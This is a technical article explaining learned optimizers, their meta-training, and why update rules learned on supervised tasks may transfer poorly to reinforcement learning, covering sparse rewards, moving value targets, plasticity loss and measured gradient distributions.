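# Learned optimizers trained on supervised tasks and their transfer to reinforcement learning

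## Basics of learned optimizers and reinforcement learning

Training a neural network means changing its weights until a measure of error, the loss, becomes small. An optimizer is the rule for changing them. At each step, it turns the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, into an update to the weights. Researchers designed nearly all the optimizers in everyday use by hand, including Adam, the most common one. A learned optimizer replaces the hand-written rule with a small neural network that was trained beforehand on example tasks.

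The example tasks have mostly been supervised ones, in which a network learns from a fixed collection of inputs with known answers, such as labelled photographs. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead acts, collects rewards and learns from the results of its own behaviour. An optimizer learned from supervised tasks might still train agents well, since practitioners use Adam for both agents and image classifiers. But a learned rule is fitted to the gradients of its example tasks, and an agent's gradients may be of a different kind. VeLO, the best-known learned optimizer, did poorly at reinforcement learning even though its training used about four thousand TPU-months of computation (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips). This may be because the example tasks lacked anything like reinforcement learning, because the rule has the wrong form or lacks inputs it needs, or because reinforcement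 learning is hard for every optimizer, including Adam. A better choice of tasks would be enough only in the first case.

### From SGD to a learned update rule

Let $w_t$ be the weights at step $t$, $\ell_t$ the loss on the small batch of data drawn at that step, and $g_t = \nabla \ell_t(w_t)$ its gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, subtracts a multiple of the gradient:

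$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

The number $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

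The corrected values $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ compensate for both averages starting at zero. Because of the division, weights with large and small gradients move at a similar pace, and multiplying every gradient by a hundred hardly changes the update. Usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$.

Both rules are special cases of a general form. An optimizer takes the gradient, possibly some other inputs $e_t$, and a state $z_t$ that it carries from step to step (in Adam, the two averages), and returns an update and a new state:

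$$(\Delta w_t,\; z_{t+1}) = U(g_t,\, e_t,\, z_t;\, \theta), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \Delta w_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the optimizer's own parameters. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes SGD as the case where $U$ has one parameter, the step size. A learned optimizer has many more because $U$ is a neural network. $U$'s other inputs may include the weight's current value, the training loss, or the fraction of training completed.

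Designers usually apply the same small network to every weight separately, so that a rule of fixed size can train a network of any size. One such rule, from Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*, has only 197 parameters. For each weight it receives 39 numbers, among them the weight's value, averages of its gradient over three time scales, an average of the squared gradient and eleven encodings of the step count. It returns a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, which combine into

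$$\Delta w = \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fixed at 0.001 to keep the first steps small.

### Meta-training

Meta-training is the search for good values of $\theta$. It repeats one loop, often a hundred thousand times:

1. Sample a task from the meta-training distribution. A task consists of a network with its initial weights, a data set and a loss function.
2. Run inner training, which means training that network for $N$ steps with the current $U$.
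3. Score the run with the meta-objective $L(\theta)$. Most work uses the average loss over the run, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \ell_t(w_t)$; VeLO's makers used the loss at the end.
4. Estimate the meta-gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, the slope of the score with respect to the optimizer's parameters.
5. Update $\theta$ with an ordinary optimizer, typically Adam, and start again.

The fourth step causes most of the trouble. The obvious method is backpropagation through the whole run, applying the chain rule backwards across all $N$ updates. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked out what happens in the simplest case, SGD with its step size $\theta$ as the only thing to learn. After $T$ steps the derivative of the final loss is

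$$\frac{d\ell(w_T)}{d\theta} = -\Big\langle g_T,\; \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} \Big( \prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1} (I - \theta H_j) \Big)\, g_i \Big\rangle$$

where $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the curvature of the loss at step $j$. The first term of the sum contains a product of $T-1$ matrices. If those matrices stretch some direction by a factor above one, the product can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The same paper has a demonstration with Adam. The researchers trained a small two-layer network for 40 steps at a hundred step sizes between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness held fixed. The runs began together and ended at very different weights. As a function of $\theta$, the score of a long run therefore has near-jumps, and a derivative taken at one point is little guide to what lies beside it.

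Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the chain rule. They add random noise $\xi_i$ to the optimizer's parameters, complete a run with $\theta + \xi_i$ and another with $\theta - \xi_i$, and compare the two scores:

$$\nabla_\theta L \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \xi_i \,\big[ L(\theta + \xi_i) - L(\theta - \xi_i) \big], \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the gradient of a smoothed score, an average of $L$ over the neighbourhood of $\theta$, which largely evens out the jumps. ES uses only the score of each run, so the score can be any number, including an agent's total reward.

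### Why run length matters

ES on complete runs takes a lot of compute, because each update of $\theta$ requires many training runs from start to finish. The usual way to reduce this is truncation, which cuts the run into segments of a few dozen steps and updates $\theta$ after each one. Plain truncation biases the meta-gradient, since it leaves out the effect of an update on everything after the segment. Persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Paul Vicol and colleagues published in 2021, correct for this bias by adding up the perturbations from all earlier segments of the same run, and most of the recent learned optimizers rely on them. However, PES does not account for effects after the last step of the run, and meta-training runs usually stop long before real ones do.

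Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed why that is harmful, using a loss simple enough to solve exactly:

$$\hat\ell(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i h_i\, (w_i - c_i)^2$$

Direction $i$ has curvature $h_i$, and its minimum $c_i$ moves randomly at each step with variance $\nu_i$, which imitates the noise of small batches. Under SGD, the average distance to the optimum is multiplied by $(1 - \alpha h_i)$ at each step, while the noise keeps the weight fluctuating with a variance that settles at $\alpha h_i \nu_i / (2 - \alpha h_i)$. Reducing $\alpha$ quickly shrinks the fluctuations in the steep directions, and the loss drops. But it also nearly stops progress in the flat directions, where training takes about $1/(\alpha h_i)$ steps. A score taken after a few steps therefore includes the drop in loss but misses most of the harm from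 slower progress in the flat directions. With no noise, or with equal curvature and noise in every direction, the greedy choice of step size is also the best one in the long run, but neural network training is noisy and its curvature varies widely between directions.

Wu and colleagues found that meta-training on real networks produced step sizes that were too small by several orders of magnitude, even with runs of 100 steps. Truncated backpropagation has a similar effect. In 2019, Metz and colleagues started meta-training with Adam's step size close to its best value for a small digit classifier. Short segments reduced the step size and worsened the results, while segments of 1,000 steps or more increased it and improved the results. Reinforcement learning agents often need very many updates, so an optimizer meta-trained on short runs would start at a disadvantage regardless of what the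 gradients are like.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At time $k$ it is in a state $s_k$, takes an action $a_k$, receives a reward $r_k$ and arrives in state $s_{k+1}$. Its policy $\pi_w(a \mid s)$, usually a neural network with weights $w$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a high return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ a little below one:

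$$G_k = r_k + \gamma\, r_{k+1} + \gamma^2 r_{k+2} + \dots$$

Nobody can differentiate the environment, so the agent estimates from $K$ steps of its own behaviour how to change its weights. The estimate is the policy gradient:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k A_k\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The advantage $A_k$ measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's average from that state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. An optimizer that minimizes a loss receives $-\hat g$ in place of the gradient of an error.

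To compute advantages most agents train a second network, the value network $V_u(s)$, which predicts the return from a state. Waiting for complete returns is slow and noisy, so its usual training target is the temporal-difference or TD target,

$$y_k = r_k + \gamma\, V_u(s_{k+1})$$

which is one real reward plus the network's own prediction for the next state. Training reduces $(y_k - V_u(s_k))^2$ and treats $y_k$ as a constant, although it changes whenever the value network does.

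Proximal policy optimization (PPO), published by John Schulman and colleagues in 2017, combines these parts. The agent collects a batch of experience, makes several passes of updates over it, throws it away and collects another. To stop the policy from moving too far on one batch, PPO takes the ratio $\rho_k$ between the new and the old probability of each action and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big( \rho_k A_k,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_k,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A_k \big)$$

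with $c$ often set to 0.2. Once an action's probability has moved beyond the limit in the favourable direction, pushing it further brings no gain. The optimizer sits underneath all this, normally Adam for both networks, and a learned $U$ can take its place without any other change to the program.

### When the examples are whole tasks

Distribution shift usually means that a model's inputs in use differ from its training inputs. For a learned optimizer, each training example is a whole task, and meta-generalization is how well the optimizer works on tasks outside its meta-training distribution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), a study of language-model-style networks, also extends the idea from samples to tasks. It notes that research on distribution shift commonly assumes that the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the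 same.

Applied to optimizers, the assumption would be that a given history of gradients has the same best update in every task, and that a new task only produces unfamiliar histories. If that holds for reinforcement learning, a wide enough range of supervised tasks might in principle prepare an optimizer for it. If instead identical histories from a classifier and an agent have different best updates, no number of supervised tasks would help. Meta-training would need to include reinforcement learning tasks, and if it also kept supervised ones, $U$ would need another input that differs between the two kinds of task.

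Learned methods in neighbouring fields have also had trouble transferring to new problems. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) reports that Ma and colleagues tested several learned meta-optimization methods on problems unlike their training problems and found that they failed where classical algorithms still worked. It also mentions a learned algorithm selector that did well on one standard suite of test functions but not on another, which its developers attributed to the low similarity between the suites.

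Among supervised tasks the plainest early evidence comes from the 2022 study of tradeoffs. Metz and colleagues meta-trained optimizers of several designs on one task at a time, either a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) or a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (pictures of objects and animals). They then measured the average training loss over 2,000 steps on those two tasks and three others:

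- a fully connected network on shrunken ImageNet photographs
- an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input image
- a recurrent language model that predicts text byte by byte

Transfer was generally poor and varied widely, even between optimizers that differed only in their random starting values. Early in meta-training, an optimizer often improved on both the training task and the held-out task, and beat the hand-designed baselines on both. With more meta-training, it kept improving on the training task but got worse on the held-out task. The details of meta-training mattered more for transfer than the design of the update rule.

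Hand-designed optimizers showed some of the same weakness. When the researchers tuned NAdamW, a variant of Adam with eight adjustable settings, on the clothing task alone, the best settings overfitted with respect to the ImageNet network and the autoencoder, though not the other two tasks. So part of the failure comes from choosing any flexible rule on a single task, which is about the narrowest possible meta-training distribution. Comparisons with Adam therefore depend heavily on which tasks were used to tune it.

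### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 result is out of date in one respect, because learned optimizers have since transferred from tiny image tasks to large language models. VeLO relied on a huge variety of meta-training tasks to generalize. In *Celo*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) used a small fixed set of tasks and 24 GPU-hours of meta-training. They created variations of these tasks by rescaling a network's weights by a random factor, in a way that leaves its initial outputs unchanged but alters how it trains. They also learned the update rule first, froze it, and then learned a schedule for the step size. They report that Celo outperformed fifteen hand-designed optimizers and VeLO on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. However, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) acknowledge in *Celo2* that the learned schedule did not work well on large tasks, and Celo2 leaves the step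 size to the user. It also rescales every update to a standard size. After meta-training on four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels, Celo2 stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights.

In July 2026, Huang, Thérien and colleagues addressed the problem of long runs in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. They observed that an error in one update carries over into all later ones, so runs tend to go wrong late. Standard meta-training still begins every run from random weights and spends most of its effort on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the state of each run at the point where its loss was lowest, just before it levelled off or diverged. The next run resumes from that state with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh. Chains of resumed runs can reach tens of thousands of steps, although no single run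 exceeds 2,000.

Used alone, these restarts made meta-training unstable, because an optimizer that is still poor spent its time in the hardest places. ELO therefore adds an expert, a hand-designed optimizer that at first makes all the updates. The weights after each step are a blend,

$$w_{n+1} = (1 - \kappa)\, w_{n+1}^{\text{expert}} + \kappa\, w_{n+1}^{\text{learned}}$$

and $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training. The meta-objective shifts in step, from imitating the expert's updates (their direction counting for 0.7 and their size for 0.3) to lowering the loss of the task itself. Meta-training took under seven hours on one H100 GPU, on the same four kinds of tiny image task. Huang and colleagues then trained two standard image networks on full-size ImageNet for 50,000 steps:

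| Optimizer | ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Small per-weight network | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| The same, with gradually longer runs and imitation | 71.9 | 67.7 |
| The same, with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

The small per-weight network is the type used in the 2022 tradeoffs study, but with wider layers. On the second image network, its accuracy more than doubled without new tasks or inputs, which fits the earlier finding that the details of meta-training matter greatly. Celo2 achieved about as much without ELO by using a different form of update. Missing tasks were therefore not the only cause of the failures among supervised tasks.

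In the ablations, imitating the expert without any resumed runs already brought a substantial improvement, so ELO may have inherited part of its new generality from Adam. All the methods in the comparison, including the learned ones, had their step size and weight decay tuned. Celo2 with ELO reached the lowest loss on language models of 30 and 124 million weights, but the hand-designed optimizer Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

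Long meta-training runs may not always be necessary. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) meta-trained a network of 37,389 parameters on runs of 160 steps. The network chooses only how to mix averages of past gradients into an update. They then used it for 100,000 steps on a small language model, where it ended with a validation loss of 3.46, against 3.81 for Adam. The comparison makes the learned optimizer look somewhat better than it is, because Adam ran at its default settings and also trained the embedding and output layers in the learned optimizer's runs. When Choi and colleagues limited the learned optimizer to the 63 steps of gradient history it had in meta-training, its loss on the same model was 3.82, no better than Adam's.

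Neither they nor Huang and colleagues tried reinforcement learning. Their test tasks were image classification, language modelling and, for the October paper, labelling nodes in graphs. In all of these, the data stay the same whatever the network does.

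## How reinforcement learning changes the gradients an optimizer receives

Supervised training minimizes an average over a fixed collection of $n$ examples:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x_i)$ is the network's answer to input $x_i$ and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The weights $w$ affect only the network's answers. Reinforcement learning maximizes an average over episodes that the agent itself produces:

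$$J(w) = \sum_\tau P_w(\tau)\, G(\tau)$$

An episode $\tau$ is one complete sequence of states and actions, $G(\tau)$ is its return, and $P_w(\tau)$ is the probability that the current policy produces it. The return of a given episode does not depend on the weights at all. They only change how likely the episode is. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla J(w) = \sum_\tau P_w(\tau)\, G(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_w(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[ G(\tau) \sum_k \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_k \mid s_k) \Big]$$

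because the environment's own probabilities do not depend on $w$ and drop out. This is the policy gradient from the previous section, with whole returns in place of advantages.

When a network misclassifies a labelled photograph, the label normally produces a gradient towards the right answer, even if the network has never been right before. A reinforcement learning agent learns only from the episodes it happens to produce, each weighted by how well it went. If the agent has never reached a reward, those episodes provide no gradient towards one.

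### Sparse reward

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a test called Deep Sea, in which an agent descends a grid of $N$ by $N$ cells, moving left or right at each row. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and the agent earns a reward of 1 at the end if all $N$ moves were to the right. Always going right therefore earns 0.99, and always going left earns 0. The action that moves the agent right varies at random from cell to cell, so the agent cannot learn it once and use it everywhere.

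With $N = 20$, an agent that moves at random earns the reward with a probability of $2^{-20}$, about once in a million episodes. Osband and colleagues run each agent for 10,000 episodes. The chance that random play finds the reward at least once in that time is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-20})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.0095$$

or about 1%. In the other 99% of runs the agent only ever experiences the cost of moving right, and its sampled gradients point left on average.

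More samples would not be enough. Suppose that the agent could compute the exact gradient, averaged over every possible episode. Let $q$ be the probability of going right on the first move, and let all later moves be random. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 2^{-(N-1)} - \frac{0.01}{N}$$

The first term is the chance that the remaining $N-1$ moves all go right, and the second is the certain penalty for the first move.

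| Moves $N$ | Expected reward from going right first | Cost of going right first | Direction of the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00195 | 0.00100 | right |
| 11 | 0.00098 | 0.00091 | right |
| 12 | 0.00049 | 0.00083 | left |
| 20 | 0.0000019 | 0.00050 | left |

From $N = 12$ on, the exact gradient for the first move points away from the best policy. At $N = 20$, the penalty for moving right is about 260 times the expected reward. After an agent has gone right nine times, fewer lucky moves remain, so it does better on average to go right again. But random play gets that far only once in 512 episodes, and even less often as training makes left more likely on the first moves.

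An optimizer that follows this gradient faster therefore settles sooner on the worse policy. Going from random moves to always moving left raises the return from about −0.005 to 0, which is a local maximum because any small change in the policy then lowers the return. Adam would speed up this climb, because it divides by the typical size of the gradient and so amplifies the effect of these tiny penalties.

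The problem remains when the costs are removed. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses a similar chain where the only reward is at the far end. The exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, and so do many of the higher derivatives, so an optimizer that also used curvature would gain little. Plain policy gradient needs exponentially many steps on this chain even with exact gradients, which is why *MADE* (2021) used it to study optimization separately from exploration. A small nearby reward can cause the same problem as a cost. In a chain from *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021), the agent can at any point take a modest reward and stop, or continue towards a larger one. The policy gradient pushes the policy towards the modest reward because it takes fewer steps to reach.

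Osband and colleagues tested three algorithms on Deep Sea: A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm with a value network, and DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, which learn the value of each action. Only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, still solved the task as $N$ grew. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that pulls the value estimates of randomly chosen states towards a baseline. A high baseline makes unvisited states look valuable, so the agent visits them. The paper demonstrates this on three exploration tasks, including Deep Sea. Both methods change which gradients reach the optimizer without changing its update rule. Since A2C and DQN fail on Deep Sea with hand-designed optimizers, a learned optimizer's failure on such a task would not show that its meta-training tasks were badly chosen.

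### Targets that move

In supervised learning, the labels stay fixed. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which an image of a 2 keeps the label 2 throughout training. A value network instead trains towards TD targets, which depend on its own current predictions and so change as it learns.

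A chain of three states shows what follows. The agent always moves from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_3$ and then finishes, with a reward of 1 for the last move and none before it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. All three estimates start at zero, and each round of training moves every estimate halfway to its current target. The targets then develop as follows:

| | Target for $s_1$ | Target for $s_2$ | Target for $s_3$ |
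|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After 1 round | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.41 | 0.79 | 1 |
| After 4 rounds | 0.56 | 0.84 | 1 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

Only $s_3$ has a correct label from the beginning. The target for $s_2$ starts out wrong and improves as the estimate for $s_3$ does, and the target for $s_1$ improves only after the estimates for $s_2$ and $s_3$ do. For the first two rounds, the estimate for $s_1$ matches its target exactly, so its gradient is zero even though the estimate is 0.81 away from the true value. Between the second and third rounds, its squared error against the target rises from 0.04 to 0.09 while the estimate gets closer to the true value. An optimizer would therefore be wrong to treat the zero gradient as a sign that learning is finished, or the rising loss as a sign that its steps are too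 large.

In real agents, the targets move for additional reasons. The policy changes during training, which changes the true values. The three estimates in the example are separate numbers, but a network computes its estimates from shared weights, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the targets for others. Randomness in the environment and in the agent's choice of actions makes each target noisy. Because the targets move, any optimizer that averages past gradients, as Adam does, includes gradients computed for outdated targets.

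The data move too. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, separate this effect from the movement of the targets. They consider an agent that stores all its past experience and keeps training on it. Let $\mu_k$ be the mix of data in storage after $k$ episodes, and $d_{k+1}$ the data from the next episode. Then

$$\mu_{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}\,\mu_k + \frac{1}{k+1}\,d_{k+1}$$

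Every new episode slightly changes the loss, so each round of training is a new problem. The agent's network starts each round from the solution to the previous one, whereas a supervised network usually starts from random weights. The old data initially produce no gradient, because the network has already minimized their loss, and the gradient from the newest of $k$ episodes has a weight of only $1/k$.

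Wu and colleagues counter this by sampling recent experience more often, and report better results with three algorithms. Their derivation assumes that the network fits the stored data completely in every round, and they isolate the $1/k$ effect by looking at the last move of an episode, where the target is just the reward and does not drift. The effect also requires a growing store of data. PPO keeps no such store, so it avoids this slowdown, but its data changes more abruptly with each new batch.

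Discarding old data can help when the environment itself changes. Störck and colleagues tested agents in six environments whose physics or rewards drifted during training, such as one in which a car's engine gradually weakened. PPO had the highest average return in three of them, which they attribute to PPO not training on outdated experience, but it failed to learn a fourth.

### Plasticity loss

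Networks that train on changing data for a long time often become worse at learning anything new. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measure this directly. They take a copy of the network in the middle of training, add random offsets to its current predictions, and train it for $T$ steps to fit the shifted values. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this removes:

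$$\mathcal{P} = \frac{L(w) - L\big(\mathcal{U}(w, T)\big)}{L(w)}$$

A value near 1 means that the network can still learn, and a value near 0 means that it hardly can. Because $\mathcal{U}$ is the whole training procedure, including the optimizer, plasticity by this definition is a property of the network and the optimizer together. A better optimizer could in principle raise plasticity without any change to the network.

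The most common indirect measure counts dormant neurons. For neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, give the score as

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_j(x)|}$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's output for input $x$. The score compares a neuron's typical output with the average for its layer. If four neurons have typical outputs of 2.4, 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the layer average is 1 and the scores equal the outputs. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, only the last of the four would count.

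Most networks of this kind use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron whose input is negative for all the data always outputs zero, and the weights leading into it get a gradient of exactly zero. An optimizer that receives only gradients cannot distinguish such a weight from one that has reached its best value. Sokar and colleagues, who described these dormant neurons in reinforcement learning in 2023, found that they generally stay dormant and that resetting them helps the agent keep learning.

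The optimizer may also cause dormancy. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) reports that a high learning rate can make neurons die during training. It also cites 2025 work by Sokar and Castro, who found the most dormant neurons in the layer with the most inputs. They found fewer when they redesigned the network to give that layer fewer inputs, so dormancy depends on the network's design as well as on the changing data.

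Networks can also lose plasticity while every neuron stays active. *SingularClip* (2026) lists two mechanisms: gradients that accumulated on earlier tasks and now point the wrong way, and a shrinking effective step size. The second occurs in networks with normalization, where multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by that constant. Weights tend to grow during training, so a fixed step size gradually has less effect. All of these mechanisms also occur in continual learning, where a network trains on a series of supervised tasks, so plasticity loss does not require rewards or an agent.

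Dormancy is an imperfect guide to the problem. In work on teams of agents, *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) improved two existing methods for repairing dormant neurons by selecting neurons by a different criterion. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers have not agreed on the causes of plasticity loss and that most proposed causes have counter-examples.

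The harm from plasticity loss varies by task. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained simulated robots on three movement tasks with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, and added noise to the agents' observations. Plasticity fell most at the very start of training. When a four-legged robot had to learn to run, most training runs that did no better than random behaviour had lost nearly all plasticity, and more noise made this outcome more common. On the easiest task, running on two legs, noise instead preserved plasticity, and the more plastic networks finished with slightly lower returns. These results are correlations, and poor learning may also cause plasticity loss.

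Resetting the networks and the optimizer's running averages every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks. But in the worst case, the four-legged robot under strong noise, training failed mainly because value estimates grew without limit. Each inflated estimate fed into the targets for others, and training never recovered.

### When updates shape the data

A bad update in supervised training mostly wastes time, because the next batch comes from the same collection of examples and its gradient corrects the error. In reinforcement learning, a bad update also worsens the data the agent collects next, which it needs in order to recover. In the task with 20 moves, suppose one update lowers the probability of going right from 0.5 to 0.4 in every cell. The chance of reaching the reward falls from one in a million episodes to one in 91 million. An update in the other direction, to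 0.6, raises it to one in 27,000. The two updates are equally large, but afterwards one agent reaches the reward over three thousand times as often as the other. Small differences between optimizers, or between random seeds, can therefore grow into large ones.

PPO's limit on each update slows the damage from a single batch, but a policy can still drift a long way over many batches.

The link between loss and performance also weakens. A classifier with a lower loss usually has a higher accuracy. An agent with a value network has two losses, and neither of them measures the return:

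- The value loss measures how well the network agrees with its own targets. An agent that has settled on always going left in Deep Sea collects zero every time, and its value network soon predicts zero perfectly. The loss vanishes while the agent misses a return of 0.99.
- PPO's policy objective starts each batch with all probability ratios equal to 1, so it equals the average advantage, which is close to zero for good and bad policies alike.

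The value loss can rise because the policy has improved. When a better policy reaches an unfamiliar part of the environment, the value network has not yet learned to predict the returns there, so its error goes up. If a learned optimizer takes the training loss as an input and has learned from supervised tasks to treat a falling loss as progress, that input misleads it when it trains an agent.

Even following the policy gradient exactly doesn't guarantee a better policy. The usual estimate weights every time step in an episode equally, whereas the true gradient of the discounted return would multiply step $k$ by $\gamma^k$. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019) gives a small example in which the agent must use the same action probabilities in every state. One action gives an immediate reward of 1 and eventually leads to a reward of 100, while the other has no short-term or long-term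 advantage. But a later state contributes twice as much to the expected update as the first state, with the opposite sign, so the agent learns to always choose the worse action. The example uses a discount factor of zero for simplicity, but similar ones exist with 0.99. It shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is, because most agents have more flexible policies.

Lan and colleagues describe a vicious spiral during meta-training, in which a poor optimizer produces a poor policy, the policy collects uninformative data, and the optimizer then learns from those data. They offer this as an explanation and did not measure each link separately. If they are right, adding reinforcement learning tasks to the meta-training distribution would not be enough, because a learned optimizer starts out poor and would have to escape the spiral first.

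### Gradients measured during training

Lan and colleagues also measured the gradients an optimizer receives. They used RMSProp, a hand-designed optimizer, to train an A2C agent for 30 million steps in a gridworld of 13 by 9 squares. Objects in the gridworld are worth either +1 or −1, and touching a −1 object ends the episode half the time. The researchers divided the run into 30 equal parts and plotted the sizes of all the gradients in the first, sixteenth and last parts.

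Early in training, gradients cluster around two separate sizes. Midway through, most are non-zero and lie around 0.001. At the end, a large share are zero. These zeros could come from a converged policy or from dormant neurons, and a plot of gradient sizes cannot distinguish between these causes.

For comparison, they trained nearly the same network, with a different output layer, to classify MNIST digits. The gradients changed during this run as well. To compare the amount of change, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the values of one distribution to turn it into another. They calculated it between the gradients of each stage and those of the whole run:

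| Distance from the whole run (× 10⁻⁴) | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 4.06 | 0.72 | 1.42 |
| Gridworld agent | 7.16 | 1.17 | 6.80 |

The distances are larger for the agent at every stage, and Lan and colleagues conclude that its gradient distribution is less stable. Some of the gap may be an artefact. The Wasserstein distance is in the same units as the gradients, so a task with larger gradients gets larger distances even if their pattern changes no more, and they do not mention correcting for this. Ratios of distances within each task avoid the problem. For both the classifier and the agent, the gradient distribution at the beginning is about six times as far from that of the whole run as the distribution in the middle is. The distribution at the end is twice as far as the middle one for the classifier, but nearly six times as far for the agent. These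 ratios suggest that the two runs differ mainly in their late stages, when the classifier's gradients have largely settled and the agent's have not.

This is a single comparison between one small agent and one of the easiest supervised tasks, and a harder supervised task might have produced gradients more like the agent's. It also covers only the sizes of gradients, not their directions or their order from step to step.

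Nor do an agent's gradients always fade towards the end. Robots usually have continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, and their policies typically draw each action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_w(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a single action, the gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s) = \frac{a - \mu_w(s)}{\sigma^2}\, \nabla_w \mu_w(s)$$

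Sampled actions lie about $\sigma$ away from the mean, so the size of this gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma$. As training makes the agent less random, $\sigma$ shrinks and the gradients grow. Grieco and colleagues proved a version of this for PPO and showed that the curvature of its objective grows as $1/\sigma^2$. In experiments on a simulated robot arm, they reset $\sigma$ to its initial value every 500 rounds of training. Between resets, the gradients grew slightly faster than $1/\sigma$, and the curvature grew at about the predicted rate. If $\sigma$ falls to a tenth of its initial value, the gradients become about ten times as large, and the largest stable step size for SGD falls to about a hundredth of its initial value.

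They then used a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changes every two million steps. Standard PPO eventually collapses on this task. Reducing the step size in proportion to $\sigma^2$ prevented the collapse, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, against about 4,000 for methods that remained adaptable. Forcing $\sigma$ to follow the same course as in one of those methods brought standard PPO to a comparable level. An optimizer could therefore supply the step size that prevented the collapse, but the agent also had to keep exploring to remain adaptable.

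### Three kinds of change

These effects change a learned optimizer's inputs at a single step, the order of those inputs over time, and what counts as a good update.

A learned optimizer's inputs at a single step can have unfamiliar values in reinforcement learning. An agent's gradients may be mostly zero, very noisy, or suddenly large, as when a Deep Sea agent first earns a reward 2,000 times the size of the penalty for one move. Supervised training has milder versions of these problems. Small batches produce noise, dead ReLU neurons produce zero gradients in classifiers too, and networks of different sizes have gradients of very different scales. Training on a wider range of supervised tasks, or using an update rule that rescales its inputs, might therefore help the optimizer handle much of this variation.

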